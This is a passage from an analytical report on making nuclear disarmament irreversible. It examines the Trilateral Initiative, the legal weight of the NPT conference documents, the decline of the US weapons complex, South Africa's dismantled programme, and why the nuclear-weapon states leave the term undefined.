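This did not matter much until states used the agreements for material from weapons programmes, rather than only for power stations and their fuel. Thomas Shea, who headed the IAEA office that tried to design a stronger arrangement, gives an example in *The Trilateral Initiative*. The United States placed 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and two tonnes of plutonium under voluntary safeguards in 1993, and it could have withdrawn all of the material at will.

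According to Norway and the United Kingdom, two groups of non-nuclear-weapon states have complained that this contradicts the commitments on irreversibility. In 2012 the New Agenda Coalition, which had proposed the principle in 2000, objected that a state could declare material surplus, place it under safeguards and still take it back for weapons. It accepted that each nuclear-weapon state would choose what to submit, but wanted the choice to be irrevocable. A year later the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group founded by Australia and Japan, called such withdrawal rights inconsistent with action 2. It added that a state could take whole facilities off the list.

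The nuclear-weapon states can reasonably answer that they never presented ordinary civilian material as disarmed, so withdrawing it from safeguards reverses no disarmament step. They can also point to action 30 of the 2010 plan, which called for wider safeguards in those states "under the relevant voluntary offer safeguards agreements". The parties presumably knew that those agreements allowed withdrawal. But neither answer covers material that a state has declared surplus to its military needs. If the state can lawfully return that material to weapons whenever it cites national security, the declaration is only a statement of its present intentions. Britain nevertheless kept its right to withdraw material when it signed the 2018 agreement, several years after both complaints.

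### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the IAEA had by then spent six years designing an agreement without this escape. Russia proposed the project, which began in 1996. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, describes it as a feasibility study with no target for how much material either country would submit. The project was meant to produce rules and equipment that any nuclear-weapon state could use when ready.

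The main legal product was a model agreement, which Rockwood dates to negotiations between 1999 and 2001. A state would have decided what material to submit and when. Once it had submitted material, it could not have taken it back for military use, and IAEA monitoring would have continued indefinitely, with narrow exceptions. The state could have exported the material to a country where the IAEA would safeguard it, or transferred it to another IAEA inspection regime. The negotiators also discussed letting a state swap it for an equivalent amount of similar material. Monitoring could have ended once the material had been used up or had become "practically irrecoverable", the IAEA's usual test.

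The working group had to decide how much inspectors should try to prove. Shea (2001) pointed out in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that what verification achieves depends on when it starts and what it covers. The least ambitious plan would have accepted only material with no secret properties left. The most ambitious would have followed warheads from the moment they came off their missiles. The working group chose to accept secret objects such as pits without trying to prove that they came from warheads, because proving it would have put more secrets at risk. Inspectors could therefore have confirmed that a container held weapon-grade plutonium, but not that the state had one fewer warhead.

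They also needed to decide how much missing material would matter. Informally, they treated a loss of about 1% of the monitored stock as possibly enough to change the strategic balance. Each country later agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium, and 1% of that is 340 kg, enough for dozens of warheads. Washington and Moscow could perhaps accept that margin while each had thousands of warheads, but it would be far too large if states had only a few dozen, or none.

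The equipment was harder to agree on than the measurements, because each side had to be sure that the other had not tampered with it. If the IAEA supplied the instruments, a host country might reject them without saying why, or never give them back. The three partners therefore decided to design, build and test the equipment together. American and Russian laboratories kept refining it after the project ended, and by 2010 they had demonstrated a working prototype. Cost does not seem to have been a serious obstacle, as one unofficial estimate put verification at about $10 million a year.

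Accounts differ on how much was left to settle in 2002. In their final report, the negotiators said they had found "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job, and Shea thinks the project was legally ready to carry out apart from some details. Mayhew lists more unresolved issues, including the conditions for irreversibility. The partners could not agree on when material had become so hard to recover that monitoring could stop. In the parallel talks on plutonium, Russian experts thought that sealing it in glass with radioactive waste was too easy to undo. American experts thought the radiation was enough of a deterrent because the United States had other plutonium it could use more easily.

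Shea ran the project and may have tended to see it as nearly finished, but both accounts can be right. The legal barrier could have worked without an answer to this question, because a physical standard was needed only to end monitoring, and material that failed the test would have stayed under monitoring.

By then, the separate plutonium agreement of 2000 had drawn attention away, and the new administrations in Washington and Moscow were less interested. They decided, in Shea's words, to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". Mayhew thinks the project was too easy to abandon because it was a feasibility study. Neither country had promised to submit anything, so stopping broke no promise. When Shea proposed reviving the project in 2008, he suggested that the first agreements could have a fixed duration, to give the parties a way out. That might have helped to get them signed,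 but it would have given up the permanence that set the project apart from voluntary offers.

### Whether the final documents bind

The 2000 conference had called on the three partners to complete and implement the Trilateral Initiative. Whether dropping it broke the law depends on the status of the final documents, and Norway and the United Kingdom write that "interpretations vary" on this.

The case for treating these documents as law rests mainly on the Vienna Convention's rule about later agreements between a treaty's parties. Neither the United States nor France has joined that convention, but governments widely accept its rules of interpretation as customary law. All the parties present in 2000, including the nuclear-weapon states, adopted the Thirteen Steps by consensus and described them as steps "to implement article VI". The five nuclear-weapon states' joint statement of 2010 also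 links irreversible disarmament to their Article VI obligations. On this view, the documents help explain an existing duty rather than create a new one, and a government that offered only cuts it could quickly undo would not be pursuing "effective measures" in good faith.

Those who see the documents as political point out that governments ratified the NPT but not the conference documents. If the parties had wanted to add obligations, they could have amended the treaty under Article VIII. Much of the wording also suggests persuasion rather than law, especially where the parties "are encouraged" to do something. A later agreement guides interpretation only if the parties meant it to, which is hard to show when the United States said at the time that not all of the text bound it.

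Shea reports that the George W. Bush administration, which took office in 2001, announced that it did not support the Thirteen Steps. One step called for preserving and strengthening the ABM Treaty. Nineteen months after agreeing to that step, the United States gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. It left lawfully, under the treaty's exit clause. The Trilateral Initiative, the subject of another step, ended in 2002, so two of the thirteen steps had lapsed within two and a half years of being agreed.

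A change in one party's position does not determine what all the parties agreed. American policy also changed again later, and in 2010 the United States joined the consensus on an action plan that asks states to report on how they are implementing the steps agreed in 2000. The documents probably carry some weight in interpreting Article VI, but little on irreversibility, where the parties agreed only to apply a principle. Even on the strongest reading, their force would come from the NPT, which a party can leave.

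### What a rule adds if states can leave

Every treaty discussed here allows withdrawal, so the law can at best make reversal slower, more visible and harder. Notice periods are supposed to provide the delay. The United States waited the full six months before leaving the ABM Treaty. But the United States and Russia both suspended the INF Treaty on the day its notice period began, and North Korea claimed to need only one day's notice. Notice periods seem most likely to work when the departing state is in no hurry, which is also when other states need the delay least.

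A rule also lets other states call a reversal a violation. Because the INF Treaty set a precise range limit, the United States could accuse Russia of breaking it with the 9M729 missile and ask for the missiles to be destroyed. Without the treaty, the 9M729 would have been just another new weapon. Since New START expired, no treaty limits the number of warheads on the two countries' long-range missiles. Either country may load more, and the other can object only that doing so is unwise.

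A breach also gives other states grounds to respond, but in a treaty between two countries the usual response is to stop complying as well. The United States responded to Russia's alleged breach of the INF Treaty by ending the ban for both countries. Goldschmidt's proposal avoids this problem because the Security Council would decide the response in advance, and that response would add inspections while leaving the state's obligations in place. This could work against a non-nuclear-weapon state, but it would be much weaker against any of the five nuclear-weapon states, because each could veto any Security Council measure to enforce the resolution against itself.

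## Institutional and political irreversibility

A state that has left its treaty and recovered its plutonium still cannot rearm without an organisation that can build weapons and a government that wants them. Institutional irreversibility means the state no longer has such an organisation, and political irreversibility means its government no longer wants the weapons. The two often occur together, because governments stop funding things they no longer want, but either can occur alone.

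Iraq lost the organisation it needed to build nuclear weapons while its leader still wanted them. It abandoned its secret weapons programme after the Gulf War of 1991, before it had finished a bomb. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reported in 2004 that Saddam Hussein had still valued his nuclear scientists' expertise, but that it had decayed since 1991. Japan, by contrast, has a large nuclear industry and tonnes of separated plutonium, but its governments have chosen not to make weapons. Japan had no arsenal to give up, so it is not a case of disarmament, but Wilton Park's 2024 dialogue listed it, with Germany, among the countries worth studying for their latency, a state's unused ability to make weapons.

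### A weapons complex as a system

In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) describes in detail how a state might lose the ability to organise a weapons programme. He borrows from scholars who study how large technical systems, such as electricity networks, grow and decline. On this view, an arsenal lasts only if people continue to fund it, train recruits, write manuals, refurbish warheads and keep politicians interested. If enough of these people stop, the system starts to break down even if nobody demolishes anything.

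In Ritchie's account, four things sustain a weapons complex: materials (such as plants, tools and plutonium), competencies (what the workers know how to do), institutions (the organisations and their routines) and meanings (people's beliefs about what the weapons are for). Each depends on the others. A machinist cannot practise without a plant, the plant closes without a budget, and legislators will not vote for the budget unless they think the weapons matter.

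If the links between the parts break, the parts can lie dormant for years until someone reconnects them. Reversal becomes much harder once the parts decay. Ritchie borrows the technology scholar Zahar Koretsky's distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, a state has stopped making something but still has nearly everything it would need to start again, as when a pit factory is idle but staffed. In strong decline, the factory is gone, its workers have retired and the records are missing. A state can still recover the capability, but with great difficulty.

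The boundaries of a weapons complex are hard to define. Ritchie notes that Britain's civil and military nuclear industries are closely linked, so a government could close its warhead factory and still employ many of the people it would need to reopen it. He expects the boundary to widen as states seek greater irreversibility. Mayhew and colleagues treat ending investment in weapons design laboratories as a separate disarmament step. But many of those laboratories also do civilian science, which participants at Wilton Park wanted to preserve. A laboratory that studied fusion only as an energy source would still teach physicists much of what a weapons designer needs to know.

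A state that closes a weapons complex also has to create new organisations to do the work. When the Soviet Union broke up, the United States feared that Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad, so it set up programmes to secure nuclear material and employ the scientists. A science centre in Moscow funded civilian projects for former weapons scientists. Another programme, agreed in 1998, tried to bring commercial work to Russia's closed nuclear cities, and a third replaced plutonium-producing reactors with fossil-fuel power stations. Ritchie reports that the programmes aimed directly at weapons and material did better than some of the others.

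In these programmes, preventing proliferation abroad conflicts with making disarmament irreversible at home. A physicist paid to do related civilian research is less likely to work for a foreign bomb programme, but also keeps more of the skills that would help the home country rearm. Participants at Wilton Park suggested that former weapons staff could become inspectors in other countries, which would be a sensible use of their knowledge but would also help them retain it.

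### The American complex after the Cold War

No country with a large, long-established arsenal has disarmed. Ritchie therefore looks for the early stages of the process in the United States of the 1990s, even though it intended to keep its weapons. After the Soviet Union collapsed, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons. The armed services offered no dedicated nuclear career, and the Pentagon folded its nuclear agency into a larger one where nuclear weapons were one of four missions. In 1996, Congress ordered a commission to plan how to recruit and keep people with weapons expertise. By the end of the decade, critics complained that nuclear policy had no focal point and got little attention from senior officials. Some critics suspected the Clinton administration of "erosion by design", but Ritchie describes a gradual decline that nobody had to plan.

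The plants declined as well. Rocky Flats, near Denver, had made the country's plutonium pits since 1952, sometimes more than a thousand a year. Federal agents raided it in June 1989 over suspected environmental crimes. Production stopped later that year and never resumed, which left the government little choice but to stop making the W88, its newest submarine warhead. In the 1990s, officials thought moving the plant's work elsewhere would take at least 12 years. Crews finished demolishing Rocky Flats in 2005, and most of the site is now a wildlife refuge.

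It has taken far longer than 12 years. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, made about 30 pits for the W88 between 2007 and 2011 and then stopped. In 2018 the government chose a plan to make at least 80 a year. *Nuclear Weapons* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, describes a plan for Los Alamos to make 30 of these and a new plant at Savannah River to make 50. The law requires 80 a year by 2030. Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, reported in 2023 that the country would reach that rate in about 2036 if everything went to plan.

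Salem (2026) reports in *EnergySec* that Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Los Alamos had "just begun" pit production, and that the goal is still 80 pits a year by 2030. The Savannah River plant is unlikely to help meet that goal. GAO estimates that its main building will cost more than $22 billion and be completed in September 2035, according to ENR, an engineering magazine. In October the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of American warheads, set the building's official baseline at $23.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). As of April the NNSA had no estimate of the whole cost of pit production, from construction through operation, that met GAO's standards.

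The reversal time for a capacity of 80 pits a year would be about 18 years, counted from the 2018 decision. Mayhew and colleagues had estimated only several years for a state that had destroyed its pit factory. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because their threshold for rearmament was ten weapons, while the United States wants dozens of pits every year, made to exact specifications under peacetime safety and environmental rules. It also has thousands of older pits, so it can wait. Some of the delay is probably by choice. Spaulding and Asplund accuse the NNSA of cutting safety corners and bypassing financial oversight to speed up pit production, and a frightened government would presumably go further.

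Still, spending has not quickly restored a working organisation. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) covers 28 major construction projects in the weapons complex. The 16 that were far enough along to have approved budgets and schedules had combined overruns of $4.8 billion and 30 years by June 2025, up from $2.1 billion and nine years in 2023. According to the documents and officials GAO consulted, common causes included poor management by contractors, poor work by suppliers, and rising prices.

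The worst overruns were at a new uranium plant at Y-12, a weapons site in Tennessee. GAO puts its cost at $10.35 billion, nearly $4 billion more than planned, and reports that a shortage of workers was one cause. The plant should be fully running in 2034, eight years late, and Y-12 will keep using a building from 1945 until then.

The best-known case of lost skill also happened at Y-12. Fogbank is a classified material used in the W76, another submarine warhead. Y-12 made it from 1975 to 1989 and then closed the production line. By the time the government decided in 2000 to refurbish the W76, almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left, and the plant had kept few records of it. Engineers built a new facility and followed the instructions they had, but the material came out wrong. They eventually found that modern processing was removing an impurity from one of the ingredients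 that Fogbank needed to work properly. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down.

GAO reported in 2009 that the Fogbank problem had delayed the refurbishment by at least a year and added $69 million to its cost, a modest sum for a country with a large weapons budget. The United States still had laboratories, trained chemists and warheads that contained the original material. A disarmed state trying to remake Fogbank would have none of the warheads and perhaps few of the chemists. But it might not need Fogbank, because it could choose a design that did without it. The Americans had to match the old material closely because they were refurbishing an existing design without nuclear tests.

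The United States has since regained the ability to make another lost material. The Department of Energy announced in *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) that Y-12 can again produce binary alloy, a specialised metal used in American warheads. Such a loss can therefore be reversed after two decades, at least in a country that has kept the rest of its weapons complex.

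The government deliberately tried to preserve one ability, underground nuclear testing. After the last test in 1992, President Clinton required the Department of Energy to be able to carry out another within 24 to 36 months. The laboratories kept staff at the Nevada test site, held exercises and maintained a list of retired specialists they could call back. Even so, a 2021 study by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which Ritchie cites, found that the test teams had dispersed long ago and that most of the equipment and facilities had fallen into disuse. John C. Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, thought the country would have to reinvent the whole testing process.

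In this case the organisation decayed even though the government wanted to keep it and had plans and staff to do so. A disarmed state that wanted to keep the option to rearm would face the same difficulty, probably with less money. But the time needed to prepare a test depends heavily on its purpose and the rules it must follow. In 2017 the Department of Energy estimated 6 to 10 months for a simple test with some rules waived, and 60 months for a test to develop a new capability.

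### Whether a state can forget how to build a bomb

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could in a sense be "uninvented". They had interviewed American weapons designers, and their argument depends on the difference between explicit knowledge, which people can write down, and tacit knowledge, which they acquire only by doing the work. A designer has to judge whether a computer model has left out something important, or whether a small change to a part will matter. Designers learned this judgement from older colleagues and by comparing their predictions with the results of nuclear tests. If the tests stop and the experienced designers retire without successors, the judgement is lost even if every blueprint survives.

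MacKenzie compared this with the car. In a world without car factories, petrol or roads, where nobody alive had ever driven and people were content with other transport, libraries might still have books on engines. But anyone who wanted a car would have to reinvent much of it.

History gives the argument some support. If explicit knowledge were enough, later programmes should have been much faster than the first. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but it still needed four years of all-out effort after August 1945 to test its own. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952. It took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though some of its leading scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war.

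One objection is that a country rebuilding its programme would be faster than the country that invented the bomb. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of making fissile material because nobody knew which would work. A country rebuilding its programme would know, and would have better computers and machine tools and perhaps a civilian nuclear industry. The Soviet and British cases do not refute this, because neither country had built a bomb before and both had suffered badly in the war. The VERTIC study estimated that an industrial former nuclear power would need at most about a decade to rebuild, even after giving up all its nuclear facilities.

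The disagreement narrows once the type of weapon is specified. Ritchie, who largely accepts MacKenzie and Spinardi's case, concedes that a fairly simple fission bomb for delivery by aircraft would be much easier to rebuild than a modern warhead. A modern warhead uses a first nuclear explosion to set off a second, more powerful one, and must be small enough to fit on a missile. It relies on the kinds of skill and special material that the United States has struggled to keep. Lost skill is therefore a strong barrier to rebuilding an arsenal like today's American one, but a much weaker barrier to building a few crude bombs, so it offers little reassurance to a neighbour who fears even one.

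### How nuclear weapons lose their purpose

The American complex recovered in part because the government decided that it still needed one. Ian Anthony of SIPRI gave such decisions more weight than the VERTIC study did. His *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, published in September 2011, the same month as VERTIC's study, covers political, societal, legal and military-technical aspects. Wilton Park later recommended it for its account of the different components of irreversibility. Anthony wanted states to consider the political and normative side alongside the technical side. Two states could both be at the third level of the VERTIC scale, with no weapons material left, while one had lost all interest in nuclear weapons and the other was waiting for a chance to rebuild.

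Anthony's distinction between societal and political irreversibility is useful because a government and its public may disagree. A government may privately want the weapons back but not pursue them because voters, legislators or its own officials would resist. The public may also want weapons that the leadership has given up. One leader's promise is therefore weak evidence of political irreversibility unless the rest of society has also come to support disarmament.

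Ritchie tries to explain how that movement happens. During the Cold War, American officials defined national security mainly as competition with the Soviet Union, and nuclear weapons were central to it. When the Soviet Union collapsed, officials began to worry about terrorism, civil wars and small hostile states, and large nuclear forces seemed to matter less. Institutional decline followed this change in what the weapons meant, as senior officials gave the subject less time, ambitious officers chose other careers, and expertise dwindled.

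Interests also matter, because in Ritchie's account a weapons programme survives as long as its leaders can hold together a coalition of people who gain from it or believe in it. Laboratories want research money, contractors want orders and legislators want jobs in their districts. If the programme ends, these groups have less reason to defend it, and some will find other business, but they also have good reason to stop it from ending. After 1992, the laboratories found a new purpose in stockpile stewardship, a well-funded programme to maintain warheads without nuclear tests. Ritchie cites research that describes stewardship as a repair of the whole system, since it gave the laboratories new equipment and a new justification.

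Walker (2020), in *On nuclear embeddedness and (ir)reversibility*, examines why states that have nuclear weapons find it so hard to give them up. Ritchie summarises six ways in which the weapons become embedded. A state builds an infrastructure for them, writes them into its military strategy and describes its enemies in ways that seem to require them. They become part of the national identity, officials stop questioning deterrence, and other countries associate the weapons with status. Demolishing plants and disbanding design teams mainly removes the infrastructure. The other five could survive the destruction of every warhead, and each could give a later government a reason to rearm.

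Ritchie thinks stigma would be the strongest form of political irreversibility. It is hard to imagine Britain making slavery or chemical warfare respectable again, though he allows that it is always possible. Chemical weapons are a good test, because most of the world has banned and stigmatised them. Syria used them against its own people in 2013 and, according to international investigators, again after it had joined the treaty that bans them. The stigma has probably helped to keep chemical weapons out of most wars, but it did not restrain Syria's government, which was fighting for survival and already isolated.

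### South Africa

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Its white minority government made six bombs between the late 1970s and the late 1980s and had begun a seventh. During that time it was fighting Soviet-backed forces in Angola and was increasingly isolated over apartheid. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and ended the programme within months. By then Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and de Klerk wanted to restore relations with the rest of the world. Many people have also suspected that his government did not want a black majority government to inherit the bombs.

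Each bomb contained about 55 kg of highly enriched uranium and used a simple gun-like mechanism to fire one piece of it into another. Workers took the bombs apart in 1990 and 1991, melted down the uranium parts and returned the metal to the state's nuclear energy corporation. The government also closed the plant that had enriched the uranium. It then shredded thousands of technical documents and drawings, finishing shortly before de Klerk told parliament about the programme in March 1993.

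Destroying the records made it harder for a later government to rebuild the bombs, but it also removed evidence that inspectors could have used. IAEA inspectors had arrived in late 1991, before South Africa admitted that it had made weapons. After de Klerk's speech they brought in weapons specialists, interviewed former staff, visited the workshops and watched workers seal two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert. But the enrichment plant had kept its operating records, and the inspectors used them to estimate how much weapons uranium it could have produced. The amount was consistent with what South Africa had declared. The inspectors also reported no sign that usable parts of the programme remained. They could not establish more than this, because an estimate of past production always has a margin of error.

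South Africa's weapons staff were harder to account for than its uranium. A few hundred people had worked on the bombs themselves. Managers tried to convert the weapons plant to commercial work, but many employees lost their jobs, and one group threatened to reveal secrets in a dispute over severance pay. In 2004 police found shipping containers full of equipment for a uranium enrichment plant at a factory south of Johannesburg. Libya was buying the equipment through the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Businessmen involved in the deal had earlier supplied South Africa's enrichment programme. The government had shredded its bomb designs, but people who knew how to equip an enrichment plant were still in business.

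South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, and in April 1994 the African National Congress (ANC) won the country's first election open to all adults. The new government had no attachment to the bomb. Anti-apartheid campaigners had spent years trying to stop other countries from helping the old government build it, and one of them, Abdul Minty, later represented South Africa at the IAEA. Under the ANC, the country helped negotiate an African treaty against nuclear weapons, joined the New Agenda Coalition and ratified the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. South Africa fits well with what participants at Wilton Park thought could happen, which was that a disarmed state could build an identity and reputation around disarmament and so have more to lose by reversing it.

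The four meanings of irreversibility explain different parts of this record.

| Meaning | In 1994 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Weak: the bombs were gone, but the weapons uranium was in store | Still limited: much of the uranium remains, under safeguards |
| Legal | Moderate: NPT membership, with three months' notice to leave | Stronger: two further treaties, which also allow withdrawal |
| Institutional | Weak: the team had broken up, but its members were alive and mostly of working age | Strong: no weapons organisation for more than 30 years |
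| Political | Strong: the new government had opposed the bomb | Strong: disarmament is part of the country's diplomacy |

Political irreversibility best explains why South Africa's disarmament has lasted. In 2015 the Center for Public Integrity, an American news organisation, estimated that the country still had about 220 kg of weapons uranium, enough for four bombs of the old design. South Africa had resisted American requests to give it up. A South African government that wanted bombs in the mid-1990s would have had the uranium and former staff who remembered the simple design, and could probably have rebuilt a few bombs within a couple of years. The NPT would have made the diplomatic consequences more serious, but North Korea showed that a determined government would accept them. No such government came to power in South Africa. Institutional irreversibility is now a serious second barrier,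 because most of the people who built the bombs have retired or died.

South Africa disarmed under unusually easy conditions. Its border wars had ended, no neighbour had nuclear weapons, and the leaders who had wanted the bomb lost power. Much of what looks like political irreversibility may be the absence of a threat, and nothing has yet tested how the country would respond to one. The political scientist Steven Flank, whom Ritchie cites, used South Africa to show that people can dismantle a weapons programme as well as build one. But South Africa's programme was small, and the five nuclear-weapon states have far larger ones with stronger interests behind them. They are also unlikely to disarm through a change of regime.

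### Whether political support can last

The usual objection to relying on political irreversibility is that governments can quickly change their minds. An election, a coup or a war can reverse a policy in weeks, while a destroyed factory takes longer to rebuild. American officials who barely thought about nuclear weapons in the 1990s have been succeeded by officials who are spending tens of billions of dollars on plants to make them. Inspectors also cannot verify intentions. They could confirm that South Africa's enrichment plant had stopped, but not whether the country might want the bomb again.

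Those who put politics first can reply that every other barrier depends on politics. A government must first want to burn its plutonium, close its laboratories or sign a treaty. A later government that badly wants weapons can leave the treaty, reopen the laboratories and make more plutonium. Wilton Park's participants accepted this when they described the technical aim as making rearmament take too much time and money to be politically viable. Such a barrier works by changing what governments are willing to do.

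The reply is right, but the dependence on political will weakens over time. A government needs political will to demolish a factory, but the factory then stays demolished whatever later governments want, while a promise not to use it needs the support of every one of them. Physical and institutional measures therefore let a government that wants disarmament constrain later governments that do not, at least for as long as rebuilding takes.

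Suppose that a country elects a new government every four years, and that each has a 30% chance of wanting to rearm, whatever the last one wanted. If rebuilding takes a year, a single government could do it, so the chance in each term is 30%. If rebuilding takes eight years, two governments in a row must want it, and the chance of that for any given pair is 9%. If it takes twelve years, the chance for three in a row is less than 3%. In this example, the chance falls because rebuilding takes longer, even though each government is just as likely to want to rearm.

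The calculation assumes that each government decides independently whether to rearm. That is reasonable if the motive is one leader's ambition or a passing crisis. But a lasting threat, such as a hostile neighbour with its own bomb, would push several governments in a row toward rearming, and a twelve-year delay would then only postpone it.

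## Why the nuclear-weapon states left the term undefined

A government that fears a lasting threat has reason to keep its disarmament reversible, and a vague term helps it do so. But the evidence that the five nuclear-weapon states left "irreversible" undefined on purpose is weaker than it looks. Much of it comes from NPT parties' national reports on how they are carrying out the 2010 action plan.

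### What the five governments reported

In their 2021 working paper, Norway and the United Kingdom reviewed these reports and found that very few states, with or without nuclear weapons, gave any detail on how they applied the principle. The table shows where each of the five used the word.

| State | Report | Uses | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2015 | 2 | A briefing with Russia for the other three on verifying arms control; North Korea |
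| Russia | 2015 | 1 | Its readiness to continue reductions, taking the strategic situation into account |
| China | 2017 or 2019 | 1 | What the states with the largest arsenals should do |
| United Kingdom | 2019 | 2 | How inspectors could confirm disarmament; North Korea |
| France | 2015 | 4 | Its former nuclear test site (twice); its former plants at Marcoule and Pierrelatte; North Korea |

China and Britain did not use the word in their 2015 reports. The date of China's later report is uncertain because the survey gives it as 2019 but cites a document from the 2017 session.

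Only France applied the word to specific steps of its own. It listed the plants that had made its weapons material, as well as its test site on the Pacific atolls of Mururoa and Fangataufa, which it decided in 1996 to dismantle "completely and irreversibly". Russia wrote about reductions it might make in future, and China about reductions that others should make. No state explained in any of the ten passages how it applied action 2, which commits every party to the principle, or action 17, on removing surplus fissile material. Norway and the United Kingdom wrote more gently that the five did "not necessarily" use the word in relation to those actions.

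The United States and Russia also left the word "irreversible" out of their reports where it would have made them look good. Both described how 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium was sold for use as reactor fuel, which has a better claim to be irreversible than almost anything else either country has done toward disarmament. Russia also described shutting down reactors that had made plutonium for weapons. Neither government called any of this irreversible. Their officials were probably not thinking about the term when they wrote the reports. If they had been trying to look good under action 17 without promising too much, they would surely have called the uranium sale irreversible.

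Norway and the United Kingdom suggest four possible reasons for the lack of detail, without choosing between them: the principle is unclear, it is hard to report on, states think they need not report on it, or they have taken no steps worth mentioning.

### What the five ask of North Korea

The United States, Britain and France were more definite about North Korea. In its report, the United States demanded "complete, verifiable and irreversible denuclearization", and Britain and France used nearly the same words in theirs. In 2019, 70 countries urged North Korea to completely, verifiably and irreversibly abandon all its nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and "all associated programmes". The UN Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto, has made a similar demand since 2006. In May 2026, the European Union and 86 parties to the NPT endorsed another joint statement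 on North Korea's nuclear weapons, according to UNODA (2026).

These demands go much further than anything the five have accepted for themselves. "All associated programmes" presumably includes the laboratories, factories and design teams that the 2000 and 2010 commitments do not cover. North Korea could not meet the demand by declaring some plutonium surplus and storing it under seal, although an American or Russian government could present the same step as applying the principle of irreversibility.

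The difference has some legal justification. The Security Council has ordered North Korea to disarm, whereas the NPT recognises that the five have nuclear weapons and requires them to negotiate. But the five can list what another country would have to give up, so it is hard to believe they have no idea what irreversible disarmament would involve. They have been less exact about how hard reversal should be. The 2019 statement lists what North Korea must abandon, but not how long rebuilding it should take.

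### What would tell the explanations apart

At least six motives or circumstances could explain this record. Most of the evidence for distinguishing them is in governments' instructions to their delegations, which usually stay secret for decades, but public evidence still allows some tests of these explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence for it would be | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|---|
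| Governments wanted to keep a reserve | A delegation opposing a definition because it would cover stored warheads | States with small reserves avoiding a definition just as much |
| Governments would not agree to cuts they could not undo | Larger cuts where they could keep weapons in storage | Equally large cuts where they had to destroy them |
| Warheads are secret | Definitions for plants and material, but not for warheads | No definition for anything |
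| Each state wanted to bind the others | Strict wording for rivals and loose wording for itself | States applying the strict wording to themselves |
| Consensus required vagueness | A proposed definition that delegations dropped | No proposal to drop |
| The term is hard to define | States with nothing to protect failing to define it as well | A workable definition that the five ignored |

### The case for keeping a reserve

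American officials have said openly that they want to be able to reverse some of their cuts. As Ford recounts, the United States dismantled thousands of warheads after the Cold War but kept a smaller number in storage in case the world became more dangerous. In 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry described one aim of this policy as "hedging against an uncertain future". That same year, the Clinton administration was negotiating with Russia over how to make nuclear reductions more irreversible.

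The two policies were compatible if irreversibility applied only to what each country had declared surplus, because the reserve was not surplus. The NPT commitments make the same distinction. They cover surplus material but not stored warheads, which suits a government that wants to protect its reserve.

That does not prove that any government asked for it. Johnson's account of the 2000 negotiations records no delegation objecting to the word in order to protect stored warheads. The differences between the five states provide little evidence either. As the hedge explanation predicts, the United States and Russia, which have by far the largest reserves, have shown little interest in a definition, while Britain, which has a small arsenal, has worked towards one. But China and France also have much smaller arsenals than the United States or Russia, and they have not joined Britain.

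A state can also hedge by keeping the factories to build new weapons. Ford reports that American officials have described these factories as a deterrent in their own right, because a rival has less reason to start an arms race if it expects the United States to match every weapon it builds. The American weapons complex shrank so much after the Cold War that it can only maintain the existing arsenal, and Ford fears that this may have encouraged Russia and China to build up theirs. He gives no evidence from Russian or Chinese decisions, and both countries could have had other reasons. If he is right, the decline of the American complex, which nobody planned as disarmament, made the United States less able to reverse its cuts but also made its rivals more willing to arm.

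### Whether reversibility helped the United States reduce

Ford mainly argues that the reserve made disarmament easier. Without it, he says, the United States "surely" would have cut its deployed arsenal much more slowly and might have stopped much sooner. Officials could accept deep cuts because they could put warheads back on missiles if the cuts turned out to be a mistake. Ford concludes that campaigners who insist on irreversibility may be discouraging nuclear-armed governments from considering disarmament at all.

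An example with invented numbers shows when this argument works. Suppose a government with 5,000 deployed warheads would withdraw 3,000 if it could store some of them, but only 1,500 if it had to dismantle them all.

| | Withdrawn | Dismantled | Stored | Still deployed | Deployed after a full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve allowed | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Small reserve | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
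| Large reserve | 3,000 | 500 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 4,500 |

With a small reserve, even if the government later puts every stored warhead back, the outcome is better because it has 3,000 deployed instead of 3,500. With a large reserve, the cut looks just as deep at first, but a full reversal leaves 4,500 deployed. Permission to keep a reserve should therefore be judged by whether it leads the government to dismantle more warheads, rather than just withdraw more.

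As Ford describes it, the United States resembles the case with the small reserve, since he calls the stockpile "modest" and the country did dismantle thousands of weapons. His claim remains a plausible guess, because nobody knows how many weapons the country would have dismantled without a reserve. There is also evidence that governments sometimes accept large cuts without this kind of insurance. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles and kept none in reserve, although they still had a way back because they kept the nuclear explosives and could withdraw from the treaty.

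Many states without nuclear weapons do not accept that this kind of cut is disarmament. In 2015 the Non-Aligned Movement told the review conference that lower deployments and readiness "cannot substitute for irreversible cuts in, and the total elimination of, nuclear weapons". Norway and the United Kingdom have said that many parties do not regard taking warheads off their missiles as necessarily irreversible.

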